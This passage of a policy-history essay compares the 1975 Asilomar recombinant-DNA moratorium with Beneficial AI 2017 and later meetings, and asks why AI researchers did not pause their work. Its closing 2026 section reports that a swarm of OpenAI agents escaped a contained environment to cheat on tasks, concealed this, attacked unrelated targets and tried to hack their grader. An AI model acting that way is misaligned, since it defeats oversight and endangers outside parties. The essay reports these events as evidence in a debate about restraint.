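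Safety research was also mostly about future machines. Scott Alexander described its cutting edge as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a goal from behaviour instead of learning behaviour that achieves a given goal. People cannot state their values very clearly, so researchers hoped a machine might learn them by watching what people do.

A related idea was to have an AI system treat its reward as incomplete evidence of what people want. Such a system would have less reason to resist someone who tried to switch it off, because that person might understand human values better than it did. The technical guests thought this was possible but said it would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from scratch. The people most worried about advanced AI therefore wanted to run many experiments, which a broad pause would also have stopped.

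A seven-month pause in 2017 would also probably have taught AI researchers little, because the systems they feared did not yet exist to be studied. The biologists had used their pause to gather experts and review the evidence on bacteria and viruses that were already in their laboratories.

### What AI researchers expected

The best record of what the wider field believed is a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Its first author, Katja Grace, had written the case study of the 1975 conference, and the Future of Life Institute helped to fund the survey. Her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. The results came out in May 2017, too late for the guests at Asilomar to read, but they show what the guests' colleagues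 thought six months before the meeting.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, this had a 10 per cent chance of happening within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74. A subset of respondents, asked a very similar question about the automation of all human jobs, forecast 122 years.

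With gaps like these, 2061 is only a rough guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists question wording and self-selection by respondents among the known weaknesses of such surveys. Grace and colleagues did check a sample of non-respondents, and found that they differed little from respondents in seniority, citations or country of origin.

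The questions about risk are more useful for understanding why nobody paused. Respondents read part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it raised at least a moderately important problem. But 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. Most of them accepted the problem but were content to leave it for later, and a researcher with that view had no reason to stop an experiment that year.

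The median AI researcher surveyed gave a 5 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. That is a very large risk by the standards of most industries, and the biologists had halted experiments over dangers that many of them thought improbable. Action on the AI risk was easier to put off mainly because the risk was further in the future.

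*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. It put the 50 per cent date for high-level machine intelligence at 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by one year.

More recent forecasts disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming that it arrives this century. The panel and the definition differ from those of the earlier surveys, so the 2050 date does not mean that expectations have moved back by three years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated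 it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

The 2016 respondents may therefore have been wrong about the dates, but the research community in 2017 could act only on what it believed then. People who expected a danger in the 2060s would have seen little reason to stop work.

### An unproven danger in 1974

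The biologists had no proof of danger either, and nobody had reported an injury from recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science*, a paper on editing human embryos, quotes the signatories of the 1974 letter, who feared new infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance". Grace found that scientists at the time often called the risks speculative or hypothetical and lamented the lack of evidence. She did not think these risks were clearly easier to assess than the risks from AI.

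In 1974, scientists agreed to a moratorium over a danger that nobody had demonstrated, so the explanation can't be that scientists pause only for demonstrated dangers.

But the biologists' fear was concrete in another way because, as Grace puts it, they had in mind very specific scenarios that might follow soon if someone took known physical steps with equipment that laboratories already had. They could imagine each stage from the tumour-virus experiment to a case of cancer. Any of these stages might have turned out to be impossible, but a willing scientist could already have attempted the first.

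Baltimore told Grace that the participants in 1975 spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because what was already possible kept them busy. Grace found no good evidence that they had tried to prevent any harm more than fifteen years in the future, and described the risks they dealt with as "overwhelmingly immediate". She thought this was the biggest difference between the 1975 conference and efforts to make AI safe. If the biologists had feared a danger in the 2020s, they might have produced broad principles too.

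The 1975 case also gives a reason to be cautious when researchers judge their own work harmless. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had first challenged Berg, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research. AI researchers probably share this bias, so if most of them saw nothing worth pausing in 2017, their view is weaker evidence than the same view from people with no stake in the research.

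### Autonomous weapons

If the biologists needed an experiment that somebody was about to do, the clearest candidate in AI was probably autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The activity has a name, and recognizing the hazard requires no theory of superintelligence, because the weapons are meant to kill people. A halt could have lasted until governments agreed on how much control a person must keep, a subject the institute was already paying a team to study.

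AI in 2017 did offer something specific to stop, namely autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter had already called for a ban on them, and people at the meeting knew the subject well. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that many of the political scientists and lawyers there concentrated on these weapons, and that he shared a car from the airport with a United Nations chemical weapons inspector.

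Weapons were built mainly by governments and their contractors rather than by the guests, so a pledge by university researchers and internet companies to stop building them would have changed little of their own work and delayed the weapons only slightly. They could also have deferred the research that makes such weapons possible, such as teaching computers to recognise objects in pictures. But the same research is used in medical scanners and self-driving cars, and halting it would have stopped a large part of the field.

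In 1974 the biologists halted work that was done in their own laboratories and was fairly easy to separate from the rest of biology. To halt work on autonomous weapons, AI researchers would have had to either make a promise about other people's work or limit their own very broadly.

### Self-improving systems

AI that designs better AI is closer to Berg's experiment in one respect, because AI researchers would build it themselves. The stricter draft that Steunebrink quoted even made verifiable safety a condition for going ahead.

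But nobody in 2017 was about to run the experiment. Grace and colleagues had asked when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply than a person. The median answer was 80 years (2096) among respondents from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, while 29 per cent thought it was probably right.

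Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They are a small forecasting group with unusually early dates, and their milestone is not quite the same as the survey's. Still, the gap of about seventy years between the two forecasts shows how remote such AI seemed to most AI researchers when the 2017 principles were new.

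A ban on self-improvement would also have been hard to word. If broad, it would have been as vague as the 2017 principle about when it applied, and would have covered a good deal of ordinary machine learning. A ban limited to systems that design their own successors with no human help would have applied to nothing at the time. Berg's group could define its pause more easily because a biologist knows when she has joined virus DNA to a plasmid.

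AI in 2017 therefore had no real equivalent of the tumour-virus experiment. The guests could have named a dangerous activity that was mostly other people's work, or one of their own that nobody knew how to do. This is a strong reason they did not pause any research that January.

### A trigger agreed in advance

Even if no dangerous system existed yet, the participants could have agreed to stop a stated kind of work and meet again when a chosen future result arrived. For example, the leading laboratories might have promised that once any AI system could do a certain task, they would not train a more powerful one until they had held a second conference. This would have set a condition for starting a halt, whereas Berg's group had set a condition for ending one.

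Draft 11A and Hassabis's suggestion that leading developers might agree to wait were partly like this. But the draft depended on someone's opinion of the risk, and Hassabis's suggestion depended on how close the developers thought they were to superintelligence. Nobody is on record as tying a halt to a result that an outsider could observe.

Grace and colleagues had written descriptions of 32 such results for the survey, with enough detail for researchers to estimate when each would be possible, and had also asked about several occupations. The table shows four possible triggers and the problem each would have raised.

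| Result | Median forecast in 2016 | Problem as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft 2 | 6 years | A program that wins at one game may be useless at everything else |
| Write clear, efficient code for simple tasks such as sorting a list, from a specification and a few examples | 8 years | The ability is useful and fairly harmless in itself |
| Routinely think of and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 43 years | Dangerous systems might arrive first |
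| Do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply than a person | 80 to 124 years, depending on region | AI might already be improving itself by then |

The coding result looks like the best of these, because a program that writes programs is a step towards AI that builds AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff using chatbots to write short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025. A trigger of this kind would probably have been met by then, while people still did most of the work of building AI systems.

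A promise to stop at a given capability would also have worked even if forecasts were wrong. Researchers in 2016 could have agreed on what they would do when a machine wrote good code without knowing whether that was three years away or thirty, and anyone who thought it was far away would have had little to lose by promising. Joshua Greene argued for agreeing to share the benefits before anyone knew who would lead the field, and his argument applies at least as well to a promise to stop.

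AI researchers had no dangerous system to pause in 2017, which explains why they did not stop work immediately. But several of them had come to the meeting because they expected danger later, so the lack of such a system does not explain why they made no plan to stop in the future.

### Whether anyone could have set the threshold

A defender of the participants would answer that nobody knew which result should trigger a pause. Researchers could easily test whether a program could sort a list, but in 2017 no one knew how its score on such a test related to the danger it posed. Many people had regarded Go as a sign of something like general intelligence, and then AlphaGo mastered it without being able to hurt anyone, as Dan Weld pointed out. A pause after that victory would have been a false alarm, and after a few false alarms researchers might have ignored a result that did signal danger.

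Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been at the conference, made a related argument that October in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought there was no agreed signal by which everyone would learn at once that advanced AI was near and that it was acceptable to act. He recalled asking a panel of famous researchers, who were mostly sure that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. A person who cannot rank the next few achievements will also struggle to say which one should trigger a pause.

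The wording would also have caused trouble, and recent experience supports the defender here. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon had to decide what the term meant. Members asked whether it still counted if people did some of the steps, or only supplied the hardware and approved each proposal. Conitzer thought that AI was already speeding up the creation of new models with human help, so a trigger based on a loose definition would already have been met, while one based on a strict definition might not be met until people had lost the ability to step in.

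The group had just as much difficulty with the condition for resuming. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributed this range to the members having quite different outcomes in mind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on when limits on AI development should end, similarly predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. If specialists could not agree on a condition with capable systems available to examine, the 2017 attendees would have found it hard to agree on one too.

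This difficulty is a stronger objection to a perfect trigger than to a rough one. The biologists had used the source of the DNA as a rough proxy for danger. The AI researchers could have picked two or three results from a list like the one in the survey, planned to review them every year, and required only a short halt and a meeting when one of them was achieved. If the trigger had come too early, they would have lost a few months. The agreement would also have made pausing the default, so a laboratory that wanted to continue would have had to explain why it was breaking a promise.

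A company that had signed such an agreement could always have argued that the result did not quite count. But that is a worry about whether the participants would have kept their word, so it belongs to the explanation based on weak self-governance. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

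The 2017 participants did not agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, though they had more opportunity to do so than the biologists had. Some of them had been predicting dangerous AI for years, and most of their colleagues thought there were decades left to prepare for it. The biologists had not agreed on a trigger before 1973 either, but they had no chance to, because the easy method of joining DNA took them by surprise. Baltimore told Grace that he knew of no one who had predicted it.

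## What other meetings modelled on 1975 produced

Beneficial AI 2017 and five other meetings held between 2000 and 2025 borrowed the name, place or method of the 1975 conference. Beneficial AI 2017 was not unusual among them in leaving research alone. Two of the others, in 2015 and 2025, each led to calls to refrain from a specific activity, but few attendees had to stop any of their own work as a result.

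| Meeting | Question | Who came | Output | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar reunion, 2000 | Would the outcome of 1975 still be possible or desirable? | About 50 people, including leaders of the 1975 meeting, historians, officials and ethicists | No formal statement | None |
| Panel on long-term AI futures, Asilomar, 2009 | How might AI affect society, and were public fears justified? | 25 participants, nearly all AI researchers | Interim report calling for research and public outreach | None |
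| Climate intervention conference, Asilomar, 2010 | How could scientists reduce the risks of experiments in altering the climate? | Nearly 200 experts | Five broad principles | None |
| Gene-editing meeting, Napa, 2015 | How should scientists handle editing of the human genome, especially changes that children inherit? | American scientists and experts in law and ethics | Four recommendations | Discouraged one medical use; bound nobody |
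| The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025 | What should people want and fear from biotechnology? | About 300 people from six continents | 27 separate "entreaties" | Wide agreement against biological weapons and "mirror life"; bound nobody |

### Long-term AI in 2009

The 2017 meeting had a direct predecessor. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of where AI might lead. He chaired it with Bart Selman, who later helped to organise the 2017 conference. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 participants. They could consider restraint because their brief, as given in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, covered the value of guidelines for research and of policies that might "constrain or bias" how autonomous systems behave.

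The panel met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009, after several months of discussion by email and phone, and the chairs presented the results that August. According to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the participants were sceptical that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They wanted more research on verifying what complex systems might do, and they suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. They also discussed more concrete dangers, including malicious software that learns about its victims. They knew of no such case, but again wanted more research, this time on defences.

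Horvitz and Selman picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and partly for its symbolism. They hoped to write a report as crisp as the one from 1975. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had met during a moratorium to deal with urgent developments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its researchers found a little disappointing. Two leading AI researchers were therefore making a version of the argument that their field had nothing to pause eight years before Beneficial AI 2017.

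The 2009 panel is a poor test of whether worried AI researchers will pause their work, because its members were not very worried. Selman recalls in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that they felt "no high urgency for immediate action". About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to interpret visual input. The 2017 participants were therefore more concerned than their predecessors, but they did not defer any research either, so a general rise in concern does not seem to have been enough to produce a pause.

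### Climate experiments in 2010

The climate conference is a closer match for 2017. It dealt with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, for example by reflecting more sunlight back into space. The invitation letter, reproduced by the US ocean research programme OCB (2017), gave the goal as proposing strategies to minimise the risks of "scientific experimentation and research". The biologists had faced a very similar question in 1975.

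The participants met for five days in March 2010. Physics Today's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010) reported that the organisers declared the research "indispensable" but wanted scientists to approach it with "humility". Participants could sign this statement. In Climate Response Fund's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*, the sponsors said the organisers would draft principles afterwards and circulate them for comment and signature.

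The 40-page report came out that November. It urged caution and international cooperation, and most of its five principles concerned transparency, according to KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010). Law professor Hank Greely lists them in a post for Stanford Law School: collective benefit, responsibility and liability, open and cooperative research, repeated evaluation, and public involvement and consent. He found no express call for a moratorium. The first three of the five have near equivalents among the 2017 AI principles, which include nothing about public consent.

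The Economist concluded that the meeting had made little progress on guidelines and had largely endorsed a set of principles from Britain, according to the blog post *The "Oxford Principles" for Geoengineering Regulation* (2010).

The climate scientists met to discuss the risks of experiments and still ended with broad principles. Experiments do not seem to have been on hold when they arrived, so they could leave without deciding which ones should proceed. Five years later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, took a firmer position. Greely notes that it recommended careful research on reflecting sunlight but strongly discouraged using the method.

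### Inherited changes to human DNA in 2015

The meeting in Napa, California, came closest to the biologists' moratorium of 1974. CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and simple method of editing DNA, was spreading quickly through biology laboratories. On 24 January 2015 some of its developers and users met experts in genetics, law and bioethics, including a few leaders of the 1970s discussions. They focused on germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. Researchers had already edited the germline in mice and monkeys.

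In *Science* that spring, the group strongly discouraged anyone from trying germline editing in patients while scientific and governmental organisations discussed the consequences. They supported laboratory research into the method's safety, and asked for public forums and a larger international meeting. *Trust in Science* finds that, as in the 1970s, informal talks led to a published call to halt certain uses and then to a bigger conference. The organisers of that conference, held in December 2015, also distinguished laboratory research from use in patients. They wrote in their statement, *On Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that if researchers edited early embryos, nobody should use those embryos to establish a pregnancy.

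The Napa group's request was as clear as the one in the 1974 letter, because a doctor would know if she was about to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But the group gave up far less than Berg's committee had given up under the moratorium. Germline editing of people was already illegal or tightly regulated in most countries with advanced biology, and in the United States it would have required permission from the Food and Drug Administration. Several members of the group had founded or advised gene-editing companies, and their recommendations left those companies free to develop treatments that affect only the patient.

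The recommendations were not binding. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, but his punishment came from a Chinese court, which sent him to prison.

### Capron's verdict on 1975

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the 1975 conference, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar in February 2000 to find out whether they could or should repeat what they had done. In an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he reported the group's consensus that the 1975 conference had succeeded "only because the organizers had deliberately narrowed the questions" to safety.

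This verdict is more plausible because the participants of 1975 were not unusually cautious. Capron recalled in a story by the US radio network NPR, also run by Connecticut Public as *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), that scientists had queued for a payphone during the breaks, mostly to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard about. They were excited about the work and still agreed on precautions. The Guardian's *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (2015) makes a similar point more critically. The subjects the biologists had set aside to reach agreement, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment, were still in public dispute decades later.

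The reunion had no such focus. Krieger (2000) reports in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits* that about 50 people talked for three days, largely about commercial pressure, and issued no formal statement. Donald Fredrickson, the former NIH director, accused companies of hiding unfavourable results. US medical centres had just reported 691 serious adverse events in gene therapy experiments, 652 of them late.

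The Center for Genetics and Society's *Say "No" To Germline Engineering* (2000), an open letter from campaigners to the symposium's participants, asked them to oppose the same kind of editing that the Napa group would discourage 15 years later. The symposium was not going to issue any statement, so it could hardly grant even this specific request.

Capron's verdict explains only part of what happened in the 1970s. A narrow agenda helped the 1975 participants agree on how to resume their experiments, but the moratorium had already been in force for seven months. Napa doesn't fully fit his verdict either, because the group discussed law and ethics as well as safety. However, they had limited the question to one use of one technique, which seems to have been narrow enough for them to agree.

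Capron thought a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle the questions that gene editing raises, and he wanted policy to come from a more democratic process. But he also regretted, in the DNA Learning Center interview *Squandering the lessons of Asilomar, Alexander Capron*, that scientists had not kept up the 1970s habit of warning the public early and agreeing that some work would be "foregone or put off for a while".

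### Mirror life and dangerous viruses in 2025

The organisers of the fiftieth anniversary meeting chose a wide agenda. Its five themes ranged from biological weapons to public involvement, and a fifth of the participants were younger researchers. The historian Matthew Cobb, who took part, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that the 1975 meeting "had one limited aim, which could be attained by a vote", whereas the 2025 meeting had much greater ambitions and inevitably fell short of them. The biologist Richard Roberts, who attended both meetings, was disappointed not to find "a really clear agenda".

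Participants spent three months after the meeting drafting and endorsing their entreaties, according to Rice University. Some borrowed directly from the containment levels of 1975. The group working on AI in biology, for example, proposed tiered access to AI models according to their risk. Its members also had a recent example of a voluntary precaution failing. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but within a month of its publication a user had put the virus data back and posted the new version online.

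Cernea Clark (2025) writes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that the discussions on releasing engineered organisms were less about drawing clear regulatory lines than about finding an inclusive way to decide. This is roughly what one would expect from Capron's verdict, given how broad the meeting was. Yet participants widely agreed on red lines for biological weapons and mirror life.

Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Two months before the meeting, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for broad discussion of the danger. Drew Endy, who helped to organise the anniversary, was one of its 38 authors. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of National Academies slides from that April, concluded that "Mirror life should not be created". According to the slides, scientists could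 plausibly make mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, with limited practical benefit.

The biologists who agreed to oppose mirror life did so before anyone could make it, which weakens the argument that AI researchers in 2017 could not restrain themselves because the systems they feared were decades away. But restraint was easier for the biologists because they could define a mirror bacterium exactly, and few people stood to lose much by never making one. A superintelligent AI system was much harder to define, and several companies represented at the 2017 meeting hoped to build something like it.

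By contrast, the 2025 participants reached no consensus on research into dangerous pathogens, according to a report in *Science* quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*. Yet laboratories already do specific experiments of this kind, called gain-of-function experiments, in which virologists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how dangerous it might become. Cobb recalls little discussion of this work, although the organisers had explicitly raised it.

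Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against these experiments, called mirror life "an easy target" by comparison. He thought people felt freer to discuss it because senior NIH officials had not taken a position on it, as they had on the influenza experiments. He was guessing at other people's motives, but the main halt to gain-of-function work did come from outside the field. In October 2014 the US government suspended funding for it until the risks and precautions were clearer, a decision Greely describes as top-down rather than self-imposed.

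The same people considered mirror life and dangerous viruses in the same week, so neither the field nor the decade can explain the different outcomes. Having a specific experiment to discuss was not enough to produce restraint. Participants accepted restraint more readily when they could name the activity and had little to lose by giving it up. Berg's committee is the impressive exception, since its members gave up experiments that some of them wanted to do.

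### How little five cases can prove

Five meetings are too few to establish a rule, especially when they were chosen because somebody compared them with Asilomar. The cases are not independent, because organisers who invoke 1975 already admire something about it and have read about one another's meetings. The 2000 reunion and the 2009 AI panel were not really set up to halt anything. It is also easy to find a pattern in so few cases after seeing how they turned out.

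Other explanations fit about as well, and the small size of the field in 1975 might matter more than the meeting's narrow agenda. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan biologist, told NPR that the work was easier to control because so few people were doing it, which Martin Rees also suspected. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

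Greely was similarly cautious in 2015, writing that it was impossible to judge the Asilomar process from a couple of examples. He also found a case in which scientists showed restraint without an Asilomar-style meeting. Those working on cloning almost universally rejected the idea of cloning a human baby, though he could recall neither a formal call for a moratorium nor a meeting to define the issues.

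## Whether AI companies paused once the danger became specific

In 2017, AI researchers had no dangerous system to stop building. By 2026, AI agents had attacked a real company and AI was helping to build its own successors, so the years in between offer a rough test of the two explanations for the missing pause. If the cause was AI's immaturity, people in the field should have begun calling for restraint as the hazards became specific, and if it was weak self-governance, those calls should have bound no one.

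Both predictions could come true, so the kind of restraint matters. A call is a request that somebody slow down or stop, and a company can join one without delaying any of its own experiments. A commitment is a promise about one's own conduct. A deferral is the postponement of a stated piece of work, which is what the biologists achieved in 1974.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited its 2017 principles in an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Dario Amodei, who had attended the 2017 conference while at OpenAI, was by then running a rival company, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He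 argued that developers would have had little to study during a pause, and compared the idea to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He had a business interest in this conclusion, but his point about timing is fair, because the letter specified what to stop before most developers could see a hazard in it.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents organised themselves to break out of a contained environment so they could cheat on their assigned tasks, and that they concealed what they were doing. Amodei said they also attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack into the program that graded them.

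The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thought it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason or to treat it as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

He also worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Most researchers surveyed in 2016 had not expected this until the next century.

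AI developers were now in roughly the same position as Berg's committee in 1974, with work under way in their own laboratories that could lead to disaster through a plausible series of steps. Their evidence was better in one respect, because they had actual incidents to examine, while nobody had reported an accident with recombinant DNA when the biologists stopped. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had caused no known real-world harm.

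### Calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 company employees signed in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who had discussed the Safety principle with the Future of Life Institute in 2017 and was by then a vice president at Google. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Scott Alexander had used the same phrase for what the 2017 conference achieved.

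Amodei went further in his essay, published on the weekend of 12 and 13 September. He wanted developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

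Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who said AI development needed to slow down. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, noted when she signed the July statement that Demis Hassabis had already publicly supported the ability to slow down.

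Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all attended Asilomar in 2017, and Musk and Hassabis signed the principles. Hassabis suggested there that the most capable developers might one day agree to wait. Nine years later, all four led companies that could have made such an agreement, so it is hard to argue that the meeting invited the wrong people.

They did not want to stop, however. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Martin attributes the preference for slowing down over pausing to a "collective fatalism" in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually invent the technology, so an indefinite pause looks impractical and the best hope is to slow development while people work out the safeguards.

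Others asked for stronger measures. On 28 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others published a white paper calling for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research if necessary. They warned that a year's worth of advances might eventually take a few weeks, though they thought this was far from certain. A group of heads of state had also called for international control of advanced AI.

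In 2017 the Future of Life Institute asked individuals to support its principles voluntarily, but it later lost faith in that approach. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), wrote that private AI companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves". He wanted binding oversight, and immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement until researchers knew how to make it safe.

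### Objections to the slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg's position was awkward because Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement and written that AI might be progressing faster than society was ready for. Zhao's signature did not commit Meta, however, just as signatures in 2017 had committed only the individuals who signed.

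President Donald Trump also rejected the idea. In late September he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he didn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of Amodei, who was winning that race. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Blue and Hogan had made much the same complaint about the companies represented at Asilomar.

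Antitrust law was another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break it. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Altman thought companies could start work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. Berg and his colleagues did not face this problem because they were not selling products.

### Promises of outside inspection

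Amodei's one firm commitment in September was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He gave the example of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and by the end of November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

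Nobody at Asilomar in 2017 had agreed to such an arrangement. It is still incomplete as a compliance mechanism, because the evaluators can discover a broken promise but cannot punish it. By contrast, the university committees of 1976 could report to an agency that funded the research.

A review by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, gives some idea of what outsiders can learn about an AI company. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. Over 11 weeks between August and October, they studied internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

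They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It may not apply to messier work without clear answers.

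Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason if the company wants the whole field to slow down, but it would also be convenient if Anthropic wanted to stay ahead.

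Anthropic had already published a report in August estimating that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private version of the same report gave a central estimate of a speedup factor just under two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Although "less than two" sounds more reassuring than "about two", the two estimates were close.

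The speed-up does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. Most of METR's evidence came from before or around the time of the September essay, in which Amodei gave the acceleration as his first reason for wanting to slow down. He had committed his company to admitting evaluators, but not yet to any particular speed.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta signed it despite Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown. The two positions are compatible, because a company can accept an audit without delaying anything. The accord has no legal force, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine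 reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

### Training that companies postponed

Companies halted some work in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training after the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, August 2026). In September, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

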